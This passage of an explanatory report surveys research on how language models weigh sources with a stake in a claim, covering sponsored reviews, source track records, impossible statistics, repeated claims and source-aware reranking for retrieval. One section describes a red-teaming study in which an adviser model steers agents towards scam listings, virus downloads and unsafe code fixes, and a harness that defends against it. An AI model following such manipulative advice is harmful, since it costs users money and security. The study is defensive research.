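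The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". The correlation rose in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the increase was statistically significant in eight. The best result came from GPT-4o when it answered a user directly, where the correlation rose from −0.01 to 0.31. Even then, the rational model explained only about 10% of the variation in the ratings.

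The researchers also tried two other reminders with GPT-4o, one about the speaker's goals and one about possible bias. The original reminder worked better in most cases, though the goals reminder did slightly better when GPT-4o reasoned in writing for a user (0.18 compared with 0.14). A developer should therefore test the wording on the system that will use it.

A higher correlation doesn't show that the reminder produced selective discounting. The correlation would be the same if the reminder had also lowered every rating by 20 points. The test included no unsponsored recommendations, so it can't show whether the reminder makes a model distrust those too.

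Correlations seemed to be lower for longer transcripts. With the reminder, GPT-4o's correlation for first-person direct answers was 0.39 on the shortest quarter of the transcripts and zero on the longest quarter. Most other comparisons showed the same pattern, which fits the explanation that other details distract the model from the speaker's motive. However, each group had only about 75 segments, so most of the differences could be due to chance. Six of the 24 correlations were zero to at least 14 decimal places, probably because the fitted rational model predicted the same rating for every segment.

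### Malicious advice in agent tasks

An agent that trusts the wrong adviser can lose its user's money or install a virus. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, on three kinds of task. In four web navigation tasks, the agent looked for a safe download of a video game among real sites, some of which carried viruses. In ten shopping tasks, it chose the best of four real listings while avoiding a scam. In ten coding tasks, it chose which of four proposed changes would safely fix a vulnerability.

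GPT-5 played an outside adviser who knew the right answer. The researchers told it either to help the agent or to steer it away from the best choice, and did not tell the agent which. In one shopping task, the malicious adviser praised a 1969 convertible as rust-free and half the price of its rivals, while the helpful adviser warned that this price was suspiciously low.

Without advice, the models solved 71% of the tasks on average. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice reduced it to 31%. With malicious advice, they solved 22% of the shopping tasks, slightly worse than choosing a listing at random. Malicious advice reduced Claude Opus 4.8's score from 75% to zero in web navigation, a difference of three tasks, but only from 70% to 60% in coding. Models that did well without advice were not reliably better at resisting bad advice.

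The researchers then asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (works against the task) to 1 (the best possible action). The average rating was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models could evaluate the advice but didn't, because they trusted the adviser too readily. This is plausible, though asking for a rating may have prompted an evaluation that the models would not otherwise have made. We also can't tell from the averages how often a model followed advice it had rated as harmful.

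Their remedy, the vigilance harness, is a program that keeps the adviser's arguments away from the decision. It sends the model three separate queries. The first extracts the action the adviser wants, the second rates that action without the adviser's message, and the third asks what the model would do by itself. The program combines the results using an estimate λ of how useful the adviser is. This λ starts at 0.5, and each rating v updates it:

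P = (1 + v)λ / [(1 + v)λ + (1 − v)(1 − λ)]

new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (P − λ)

The first line is Bayes' rule, treating a good rating as evidence that the adviser means well. The second moves λ part of the way towards the result, and further when the rating is more extreme. If the adviser's choice differs from the model's own, the program follows the adviser only if λ exceeds τ, the model's estimated success rate without advice.

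Robinson and colleagues compared the harness with a two-sentence warning that the recommendation might be helpful or manipulative and that the agent should follow it only if it seemed correct. The last column of this table is based on the assumption that half of all advisers are malicious.

| Condition | Success with malicious advice | Success with helpful advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with no protection | 30.6% | 91.1% | 60.9% |
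| Warning | 48.7% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| Harness | 66.9% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| No advice at all | 71.2% | 71.2% | 71.2% |

The harness is much better than no protection, but on these figures an agent that ignored all advice would do about as well. With the warning, models lost nearly as much from good advice as they gained against bad advice, and in the coding tasks the warning barely helped against bad advice. It may just have made the models warier of all advice. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when users disputed models' answers. Telling models to revise their answers only on checkable evidence improved discrimination in just one of seven.

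The harness used so little of the good advice because of its formula. The shopping and coding tasks involve a single choice, so λ changes only once, to 0.5 + v|v|/4. Even a perfect rating raises it only to 0.75. A model that succeeds 67% of the time without advice will therefore follow an adviser who disagrees with it only if the rating is above about 0.82. If τ is 0.8, the program never follows such an adviser, and if τ is 0.2, it always does. As expected, with τ at 0.2, the models failed all the shopping and coding tasks under malicious advice and solved all of them under helpful advice.

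A τ of 0.5 makes the program follow any advice with a positive rating. In the coding tasks, this gave a success rate of 55% with malicious advice and 100% with helpful advice, or 77.5% on average, compared with 67% without advice. In shopping, the average was 76%, compared with 68%. The researchers' higher τ would do better than 0.5 only if about 70% of advisers were malicious. But a τ of 0.5 failed in web navigation, where models gave even the correct next step an average rating of only 0.05. A developer would have to choose τ for each kind of task based on the share of bad advice and the accuracy of the ratings.

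The harness also requires a model that can judge the advised action. Robinson and colleagues tried it on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game where the models were worse at recognising bad moves, and there the simple warning worked better against malicious advice. *Verification Required* (2026) reports a related result for a model that another model is trying to persuade. The receiver judged best when it could check what the sender disclosed, and worst when the sender could make claims without penalty and the receiver could verify none of them. A retrieval-augmented model can rarely test a laptop, so to judge a claim that one is "best in its class", it needs to know what the speaker gains.

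### Whether models consider self-interest at all

A model can't discount a review for the reviewer's motive if it doesn't take that motive into account. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, compared how models and people explain the behaviour of a whistleblower. Dr Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided, and either stays silent or tells the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a newspaper. The models answered as simulated survey participants and rated 12 statements about Dr Bauer's motives from 1 to 6.

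When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, Google's Gemma 4 12B rated self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower than people did. It also rated the intent to harm the colleague lower and concern for others higher. Four Claude models from 2026 showed the same pattern, rating self-interest 0.10 to 1.46 points lower than people did. Dr Bauer is imaginary and has no true motive to compare the ratings with, so the gap could arise because people are too cynical.

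A model might give low ratings because it doesn't infer the motive, or because it infers the motive but avoids mentioning it, perhaps because its training discouraged accusations. To tell these apart, Wu and Shi used linear probes on Gemma. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates, from the numbers inside a model, whether certain information is present. They trained one probe for each motive on short texts about 70 everyday events, with four versions of each event, each giving a different motive. They then applied the probes just before Gemma gave its rating.

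The researchers put the probe's reading and the rating on the same scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 the level for texts that state its opposite. These are the results when Dr Bauer told the compliance office:

| Motive | Reading inside the model | Rating in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
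| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |

Self-interest and intent to harm were about as strong in Gemma's answer as inside the model, with differences within the margin of error, so there was no sign of a suspicion inside the model that the answer left out. Duty and concern for others were much stronger in the answer. Wu and Shi conclude that malice is already missing inside the model and that the extra virtue is added when it answers.

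This evidence is stronger for malice than for self-interest. When the researchers added a sentence giving Dr Bauer a grudge, the internal reading rose by 0.24 and the rating for intent to harm by 0.20. When they instead made the two doctors rivals for a job, the rating for self-interest rose by 0.50 but the internal reading rose by only 0.03, with a wide margin of error. Gemma had evidently taken the rivalry into account, but the probe largely did not pick it up. The probe did respond when the text stated outright that Dr Bauer hoped to advance his career, so it may detect stated self-interest better than implied self-interest, which is the kind a model has to detect in most reviews.

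Gemma also completed a sentence about why an insurance employee had reported colleagues, or kept quiet about them. At most 1% of its completions mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers. When the researchers added a grudge to the story, Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93%. But when the employee kept quiet, all of Gemma's completions mentioned self-interest, compared with 81% of people's answers.

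Wu and Shi also raised the self-interest ratings to the human average by changing the numbers inside Gemma. But the change raised the ratings for intent to harm too, and made Gemma overrate concern for others even more. A developer who did this to a retrieval-augmented model might make it suspicious of the wrong sources.

The results may not apply to product reviews, because a whistleblower usually takes a risk while a paid reviewer earns money. If they do apply, telling a model to be more open about motives wouldn't help much, because there would be no hidden suspicion to express. A note stating who paid for the page should help more, as the added sentences did in the whistleblower case.

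### A test for retrieved pages

None of these experiments measures whether a model gives the right weight to a web page whose author has a stake in the claim. A developer could test this by asking for the probability that a laptop is the best in its class, first without the page and then with it. The page's text should stay the same across versions, with only an attached note changing to say that the author has no connection with the maker, that the maker paid for the review, or that the author is paid only if the buyer is still satisfied after a year. Each version needs a new conversation so that the model can't compare them.

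The useful measure is the change in log odds, which shows the size of the discount. Using the figures from the earlier laptop example, an independent tester's praise should add 2.2 to the log odds and the vendor's only 0.1. The third note tests whether the model distrusts all paid authors, even one who gains only when the buyer does. For real products, laboratory results that the model hasn't seen can show whether its final probabilities are accurate.

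The developer should repeat the test with a checkable claim, such as a 20-hour battery life. If the maker's payment leads the model to discount this claim as much as it discounts "best in its class", the model has learned blanket scepticism.

A further run should leave out the note but keep the maker's web address or a commission disclosure on the page. If the model discounts the praise only with the note, it can use a stated motive but fails to infer one from the page, and better provenance metadata may be enough to fix this. If it doesn't discount the praise even with the note, the developer has to change how the system weighs sources or how the model is trained.

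## Testing which signs of credibility move a model's answer

A model that gives a paid review full weight may not have recognized that the review was paid for, or it may have recognized this and not used that fact in its answer. Developers need separate tests for recognition and use. They test recognition by asking the model which source is more reliable. They test use by changing the sign of reliability, keeping everything else the same, and measuring how much the answer changes. The two tests need to run in separate conversations, because a model that has just identified the less reliable source may treat it more carefully in its next answer.

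Researchers have tested how track records, statistical errors, types of publisher and writing style affect models' answers. Only one of the studies also tested disclosures of conflicts of interest, and these barely changed the answers.

### Swapping two sources' track records

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which sources disagree. In a typical one, a binder is in either the upper or the lower cabinet, and two observers give different answers. The scenario lists how eight earlier reports by each observer turned out. One observer was right seven times and the other four times, which is no better than guessing. The researchers then swap the two track records and leave the reports as they were. If A and B are the two answers, the effect of the swap is

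Δ = P(model chooses B | B's source has the better record) − P(model chooses B | A's source has the better record)

A model scores 100 percentage points if it always sides with the better record and 0 if it ignores the records. These results cover six of the 13 models and come from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last column shows how much the answer changed when two reports came from separate observations instead of a shared one.

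| Model | Named the better source | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of independent evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 0.7 |

All six models could name the better source almost every time, but this is almost no evidence of whether that source would influence their answers.

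Qwen3.8-27B's 99.5% score overstates its recognition, because it covers only pairs of observers with unequal records. When both observers had the same record, the model recognised this at most 3% of the time, compared with 99% for GPT-6 Sol. Reasoning may explain part of the difference, because the Qwen models ran without a reasoning phase while the commercial models used their providers' settings.

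A score of 0 is also not necessarily a mistake. Each scenario includes a trusted record of where the binder was that morning, and the later reports identify the binder only partly, so a model could reasonably fall back on the morning record. Zhang and colleagues therefore set no correct answer for these questions and measured only how the answers changed. If the two cabinets were equally likely beforehand, a good reasoner would always side with the better observer, whose report would have a likelihood ratio of 7, compared with 1 for the other observer's.

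The results for independent evidence depend on how the reports are arranged. In another set of scenarios, a messenger passes on one observation, and then a second messenger either passes on the same observation or brings a separate one. The separate observation moved GPT-6 Sol's answer by 42.3 points, compared with only 0.7 in the table. A developer therefore can't assume that a model gives independence one fixed weight.

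In these scenarios, adding a second messenger who only copied the first one's observation should have had no effect, but it moved Claude Opus 4.7 by about 27 points. Giving that messenger a separate observation moved it by another 27. GPT-5.4 moved only about 4 points for the copy and 75 for the separate observation, but it hardly used the track records. A model can therefore handle copied listicles well and still ignore a publisher's history of false claims.

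### Stating the evidence again, with a rule for using it

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use the track records. They inserted text with no new evidence just before the question. The table gives the effect of swapping the records, in percentage points, across all 500 scenarios.

| Text inserted before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
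| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts again, in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Organised facts and a weighting principle | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Under the weighting principle, the model should consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened. It should not count repeated reports of one observation as separate support. Adding the principle raised the effect by 39.2 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 47.2 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Organising the facts by source made little difference to the models' use of track records.

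The records still did not affect the smallest model's answers, even though the principle increased its response to a separate observation from 36.2 to 58.2 points. The three models still answered correctly every time a trusted check settled the question, so the added text did not make them discount conclusive evidence.

These results suggest placing a provenance note close to the question and telling the model how to use it. But the researchers never tested the principle without the organised facts, and none of the facts concerned payments or ownership.

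### Statistics that cannot be right

Earlier work by Wan and colleagues (2024), *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, examined how the way a page is written affects a model's answer, using real web pages that gave conflicting answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A page's relevance to the question influenced models far more than its style did. Scientific references and a confident tone generally had no effect or a negative one.

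Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found that models respond strongly to a description of how someone reached a number. The two Amazon researchers wrote workplace chat threads in which four sources estimate the same quantity: a senior colleague, an outside institution, an analyst and a third party. The topic is customer retention at a start-up, the return on an advertising campaign, or the prevalence of a disease. The model then gives its own estimate, and the researchers calculate how much it relied on the analyst:

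source preference index = (estimate − consensus) / (focal value − consensus)

The focal value is the analyst's number, and the consensus is the average of the other sources' numbers. For example, the analyst might put retention at 75% while the other sources put it at 45%, 48% and 45%, an average of 46%. If the model answers 60%, the index is (60 − 46)/(75 − 46) = 14/29, or 0.48. An index of 0 means the model followed the consensus, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's number.

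In some threads the analyst gives only the number. In others the analyst also describes a study of 2,400 customer accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of either 72% to 78% or 74.97% to 75.03%. The narrower interval is impossible for a sample this size, because sampling error alone would give about 73.3% to 76.7%. The claimed precision would require about eight million accounts.

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, the plausible study raised the index by 0.445 on average across six models, compared with the bare number. Much of that increase may be justified, because a described analysis is better evidence than an unexplained figure. But adding impossible statistics to the description of the study had about 74% of the extra effect that adding valid ones had. The impossible statistics should have added nothing, and they might have made a suspicious reader trust the analyst less.

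Pradhan and Goley also showed the models each claim by itself and asked for a statistical review. All six models identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of reviews, but they also criticised every valid claim. The models could therefore find the flaw when prompted to look for one, but the reviews don't show that they could tell valid claims from flawed ones.

### Where the gap is clearest

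The 74% figure combines three topics with quite different results, which the table shows for Claude Opus 4.5. The last three columns give the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, averaged over threads with different levels of agreement. An equal share would be 25%.

| Topic | Found the flaw when reviewing the claim alone | Study without statistics | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
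|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Advertising return | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Disease prevalence | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

On customer retention, the model gave the analyst no extra credit for the impossible interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 followed almost the same pattern. When the researchers asked which source was most credible, Opus 4.5 clearly took the flaw into account, choosing a lone analyst in 94% of the retention threads without statistics but only 52% of those with the impossible interval.

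The flaw in the advertising claim was that its p-value, a measure of how surprising a result would be by chance, was too small for the number of regions in the experiment. Opus 4.5 rarely found this flaw when it saw the claim alone, so it is unlikely to have used it in a thread.

The disease example is the best evidence that a model can be able to spot a flaw in a claim and still fail to discount the source. The analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater measurements and clinical data, which is higher than the noise in such measurements allows. Opus 4.5 usually found this flaw when it reviewed the claim alone. In the threads, however, the analyst influenced its answer more when the reported correlation was 0.97 than when it was a plausible 0.71.

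A model that can find a flaw may not check for it while answering another question. In the retention threads, Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible statistics in only 15% of its reasoning traces, and it still endorsed the analyst in 65% of those. In one trace, it described the interval as "extraordinarily narrow" and then called the analyst's figure "the most methodologically rigorous". In the other two topics, it questioned the statistics less than 2% of the time.

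Measurements inside two open models also suggest that the check often doesn't happen. Pradhan and Goley used linear probes, the same kind of formula Wu and Shi used to look for motives. On isolated claims, the probes separated valid from impossible statistics with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the threads, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. The information could still have been present in a form these probes can't detect.

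A developer therefore needs to distinguish three failures: the model may be unable to recognise a bad source, it may not check the source during the task, or it may check and then ignore the result. Asking the model about the source in a separate conversation detects only the first. The reasoning trace can help distinguish the other two, though it may omit some of what affects the answer.

### Prompts that ask for more scrutiny

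Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the system prompt. A general request to evaluate all sources critically had little effect. A statistical prompt told the model to check that each source's numbers were consistent. A more specific checklist named the kinds of error the researchers had planted, such as an interval too narrow for the sample size. The table gives the change in the source preference index when the analyst stood alone.

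| Model | Statistical prompt: impossible statistics | Statistical prompt: valid statistics | Checklist: impossible statistics | Checklist: valid statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.04 | −0.04 | +0.12 | +0.24 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | −0.19 | −0.16 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
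| GPT-5.4 | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.22 | −0.04 |

Prompts that substantially reduced reliance on impossible statistics also reduced reliance on valid ones. Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produced blanket scepticism. That describes Sonnet 4.5 under the statistical prompt well, since its reliance on valid statistics fell slightly more than its reliance on impossible ones.

Some of the other results are more favorable to the prompts. Without an added prompt, Opus 4.5 relied on valid statistics only 0.01 more than on impossible ones. The statistical prompt widened this difference to 0.20 and reduced reliance on the valid statistics by only 0.05. The checklist widened the difference in all six models, though in Qwen and OLMo it also increased reliance on the impossible statistics. A prompt can be partly selective and still do some damage, so a developer needs both columns to judge whether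 the trade is worthwhile.

The checklist also had an easier task than any real defence would, because its author knew which errors to expect. The weighting principle in the binder scenarios was easier to apply because the track records were already in the text, whereas a model checking a confidence interval has to do a calculation first. A note such as "Halden paid for this review" is more like a stated track record, so there is some reason to expect that a rule for using it would help.

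### Types of publisher and repeated claims

Some provenance notes can include only the type of publisher a page has. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how this information affects the answers of 13 open-weight models. They gave each model two tables that described the same invented person, product or event but differed in one detail, and asked for that detail. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer. Because the sources were invented, the models could not rely on prior knowledge of a real publisher.

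The combined ranking put government agencies first and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users below them. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations, and social media accounts with more followers.

This ranking measures reputation, and it could mislead a model about which sources have a stake in a claim. A ministry reporting on the success of its own programme has a stake, but the ranking would still favour it, as a government source, over an unpaid hobbyist who has none.

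Schuster and colleagues set a government table against a social media claim and presented the claim in three ways. Repeating the claim was enough to overturn the ranking. The shift is in percentage points, compared with a single social media source.

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |
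| One table that names both users | 6.2 |

All 13 models favoured the social media claim when it appeared in two tables, even when both tables came from the same person. When it appeared in only one, they generally still preferred the government's claim. Repeating the text therefore affected their answers far more than adding a second person did. The second person should matter more, because two users may have separate evidence, while one user who repeats a claim adds none. A search that returns several copies of Shopify's ranking would create the same problem.

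The researchers then told the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning one small model reduced the effect much more.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 139 of the 195 combinations of model and source comparison, the stated preference had the same direction as the behaviour but was significantly stronger. In another 38, the model significantly preferred one source in its behaviour and the other when asked. A questionnaire about sources can therefore be wrong even about which source a model favours in its behaviour.

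The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025 and had to answer without reasoning first. Some later models may handle repetition better, since GPT-5.4 responded only slightly to copies in the binder scenarios, but Claude Opus 4.7's response suggests that the problem has not disappeared.

### Bad sources that nothing contradicts

A direct contradiction helps a model act on the quality of a source. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) showed this with three tasks in *The SMeL Test*. They generated documents in the style of sites such as Encyclopaedia Britannica, Reddit and a fan fiction archive, and labelled each with a matching web address. All the prompts told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table gives the error rates with fan fiction as the bad source and, in tasks that also had a good source, Britannica as the good one.

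| Task | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only fan fiction has the answer | 99.8% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
| Choose between contradictory figures | 24.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Write a summary without using the fan fiction | 29.5% | 48.7% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose the encyclopaedia's figure over the fan fiction's. But it repeated the fan fiction's figure when there was no alternative, and used the story in nearly half of its summaries. All the models could identify the more trustworthy sources when asked separately.

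In one summary task, Gemini 2.5 Pro began with a warning that fan fiction is creative writing and needs caution. Its draft still mentioned grants that appeared only in the story, and the final version named the fictional grant programme.

Vendor claims often go uncontradicted. A vendor's page may call a product the "easiest" to use, while independent pages discuss its price and features without addressing that claim. A test that always includes an independent source that disagrees will probably overestimate how well the model handles uncontradicted claims. Testing those claims would require different scoring from a test where the only source is fiction. Declining to answer is sensible when the only source is fiction, but with a vendor's page the model can usually report the claim and attribute it to the vendor.

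The generated documents may also be too easy to tell apart. Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the contradiction task with real news articles from Reuters and a set of unreliable sites. They inserted an invented detail into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate was 28.8%, compared with an average of 20.3% for the generated documents. The researchers suggest the articles' similar styles made the task harder. Sponsored and independent reviews can be at least as similar in style.

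Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate on the real articles was 24.0%, but that counts the 22% of the time it answered "I don't know", so it seldom chose the unreliable site's version. A developer testing selective discounting should record separately whether a model accepted the unreliable source's claim, rejected a reliable source's claim or answered "I don't know".

### Whether each piece of evidence gets the right weight

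A model can choose the better of two sources without knowing how much better it is. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) measured how much evidence changed models' beliefs. They gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a gene in a certain kind of cancer cell. The models then received up to 16 related experimental results and stated a probability as the evidence accumulated. Each hypothesis came from a real experiment whose result the models never saw, so the researchers could check the probabilities against it.

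The weight a model gave to result k is the change in its log odds:

wₖ = log[pₖ / (1 − pₖ)] − log[pₖ₋₁ / (1 − pₖ₋₁)]

This weight is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that the model implicitly assigned to the result. Igoe and colleagues compared these weights with how often the hypotheses were supported, and summarised the comparison as a slope. A slope of 1 means that the updates were the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means that they were too large.

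Every model had a slope below 1. Qwen3-30B-A3B without reasoning had the lowest, at 0.13. When its answer implied that a result had multiplied the odds by 10, the outcomes justified multiplying them by only about 1.3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also overreacted, but less. A version of Qwen that the researchers trained on the task reached 0.89, the only slope whose margin of error included 1.

On average, the models changed their probabilities in the right direction. Supporting results raised them, opposing results lowered them, and inconclusive results had little effect. The models erred in the size of the changes and in which evidence they treated as relevant. For example, they gave too little weight to results for other drugs that work the same way as the drug in the hypothesis.

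The same calculation could measure whether a model discounts a sponsored study by the right amount. The researchers say their method could assess conflicts of interest, but they didn't test any. Their results suggest that checking the direction of a discount isn't enough, because a model that overreacts to evidence could correctly trust a study less after reading a funding note but discount it far too much.

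### The only test of a conflict of interest

The experiments differ in how closely they resemble a decision about an interested source.

| Study | What varied | Tests a stake? |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Relevance and writing style | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Track record, quality, independence and timing | No |
| Pradhan and Goley | Methods, statistics and disclosed conflicts of interest | Partly |
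| Schuster and colleagues | Type of publisher, popularity and repetition | No |
| Ahdritz and Kleiman | Reputation and style of the site | No |
| Igoe and colleagues | Strength and relevance of experimental results | No |

In the workplace threads, Pradhan and Goley disclosed or withheld a conflict of interest for each source except the senior colleague. Disclosure raised the source preference index by only 0.018 on average, and by 0.056 when the analyst stood alone. The plausible study had raised it by 0.445.

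The average combines disclosures about the analyst with disclosures about two of the analyst's rivals, so its positive sign doesn't necessarily mean that the models trusted a conflicted analyst more. The index would also rise if a rival's conflict made the models rely less on that rival. Opposite effects could also have cancelled out, so a near-zero average doesn't prove that the models ignored the disclosures.

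Many of the disclosures were also weak or irrelevant. In the clearest one, an advertising agency used its favourable results to ask for double its fee. In the retention threads, a customer that praises the start-up "came in on the B", meaning it invested in an earlier funding round, but the thread doesn't explain the phrase. Several of the disease threads disclose no stake. One mentions that the analyst had presented the same model at a conference, and another mentions that the model had predicted an earlier surge, which is a reason to trust it more.

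The result is therefore weak evidence of how models would treat a plain statement that a vendor had paid for a review. It does suggest that a passing hint about someone's interests has little influence compared with an impressive description of their methods. The weak correlations in the YouTube sponsorship experiment are consistent with this.

A clearer test would combine real stakes with the swap from the binder scenarios. The model reads two reviews that recommend different laptops. In one version, a note says that the maker of the first laptop paid for the first review. In the other, the note says that the maker of the second laptop paid for the second review. If the model uses the stake, its recommendation should move towards whichever laptop has the unpaid review. In a separate conversation, the developer asks the model which reviewer had a reason to favour a product. A model that answers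 correctly but recommends the same laptop in both versions can identify the stake without using it.

The developer should show the model each pair of reviews in both orders, because changing the order alone moved Qwen3.5-27B's answers by 43.7 points in the binder scenarios. The developer should also test a note of the same length that doesn't mention payment. In the same model, irrelevant text reduced the effect of order from 41.8 to 16.0 points across all 500 scenarios, so a note can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't use its content.

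## Weighting interested sources in search, ranking and aggregation

A developer who uses a model through an API can't retrain it but can control what it reads. The system can remove a page from an interested source, lower its rank, label it, or get a separate answer from each source and combine the answers in a weighted vote. The first three methods depend on the provenance record, while with voting the system can estimate each source's reliability from the answers themselves.

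Removing interested sources is the simplest option, but it discards useful facts such as Shopify's $29 price. It makes sense mainly for pages with nothing useful apart from their interested claims, such as mass-produced "best software" pages.

### Multiplying similarity by a source prior

A system can demote interested pages with a simple formula:

score = similarity × source prior

The similarity measures how closely the page matches the query. The source prior is the system's numerical estimate of how reliable a source is, made before reading its text.

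Suppose a user asks which espresso machine under $700 makes the most even espresso. The search finds five pages about the Duo, whose maker, Halden, paid Dana Reyes for a review. The machine and the numbers are invented.

| Page | Similarity | Source prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory's comparison | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Newspaper's review | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Owner's forum post | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
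| Reyes's paid review | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Halden's product page | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Similarity alone would have put Halden first and Reyes second. With the prior, they come last, and if the system passes only three pages to the model, neither is included.

Now the user asks how much water the Duo's tank holds. Only Halden and Reyes give the capacity. The laboratory tested the coffee, the newspaper calls the tank "roomy", and the forum post is a complaint about a leak. This table gives the scores with the same priors as before, then with priors meant for specifications.

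| Page | Similarity | Score with the fixed prior | Prior for specifications | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden's product page | 0.95 | 0.29 (4th) | 0.95 | 0.90 (1st) |
| Reyes's paid review | 0.70 | 0.28 (5th) | 0.85 | 0.60 (2nd) |
| Testing laboratory's comparison | 0.60 | 0.57 (1st) | 0.95 | 0.57 (3rd) |
| Newspaper's review | 0.55 | 0.44 (2nd) | 0.80 | 0.44 (4th) |
| Owner's forum post | 0.50 | 0.30 (3rd) | 0.60 | 0.30 (5th) |

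With the fixed prior, the model gets three pages that don't answer the question. The second set of priors puts Halden first, because customers can easily check a tank's capacity and the company is liable for a false figure. The ranking for the espresso question stays the same, since Halden's prior for comparisons is still 0.30.

The right prior depends on what type of claim the user wants. A small classifier can sort most questions into specifications, prices and comparisons. "Is the Duo worth $650?" needs both a price and a judgement, so the system could run two searches with different priors. It could instead classify passages, because a table of specifications and a slogan on the same page often end up in different windows.

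The prior only affects which pages reach the model. If Halden's page comes third, the model gets the same text as if it had come first, and may treat all of it as true. The formula also has no effect when every candidate is a vendor with the same prior, because the order doesn't change. A developer could therefore reserve two of the five places for independent sources and run another search if the first finds none.

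### A test on 120 health documents

In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) tested the formula on ten medical queries. Their priors ranged from 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers and 0.90 for government sources to 0.40 for users' posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text. For each query, the system retrieved 15 of the 120 documents by similarity, applied the priors and kept the top five.

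Precision among the top five documents rose from 0.48 to 0.72, or from an average of 2.4 relevant documents to 3.6. The researchers counted any document that matched the topic as relevant, whatever its source, so the improvement probably arose because on-topic documents in this collection tended to come from highly rated sources. That may not be true elsewhere.

The collection also contained ten documents with false or misleading medical claims. Adding the priors reduced their share of the top five results only from 0.32 to 0.28, and on two queries the share rose. Every query still returned at least one of these documents, yet precision reached 1.00 on some queries. Either some misleading documents counted as relevant or the precision figures come from searches without them. Either way, the gain in precision is little evidence that the priors protect against misleading pages.

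Widening the gap between the highest and lowest priors improved precision up to a point. On four of the queries, precision was 0.50 without priors, 0.55 with a gap of 0.25, and 0.80 with a gap of 0.65. A gap of 0.89 brought no further gain.

The test assumes that the system can identify poor sources from metadata. All ten misleading documents were labeled "AI-generated" or "user-generated", so they got low priors. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon point out that a document falsely labeled "peer-reviewed", for example, would avoid the penalty. Their source types also don't show whether a source has a stake in the claim, so a company's trial of its own drug would get a prior of 0.95 if a journal published it. A developer who wants to demote interested sources would have to set the priors from the provenance record instead.

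### Letting the sources vote

A system can also estimate each source's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, call their version Reliability-Aware RAG. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) It estimates reliability before any user asks a question:

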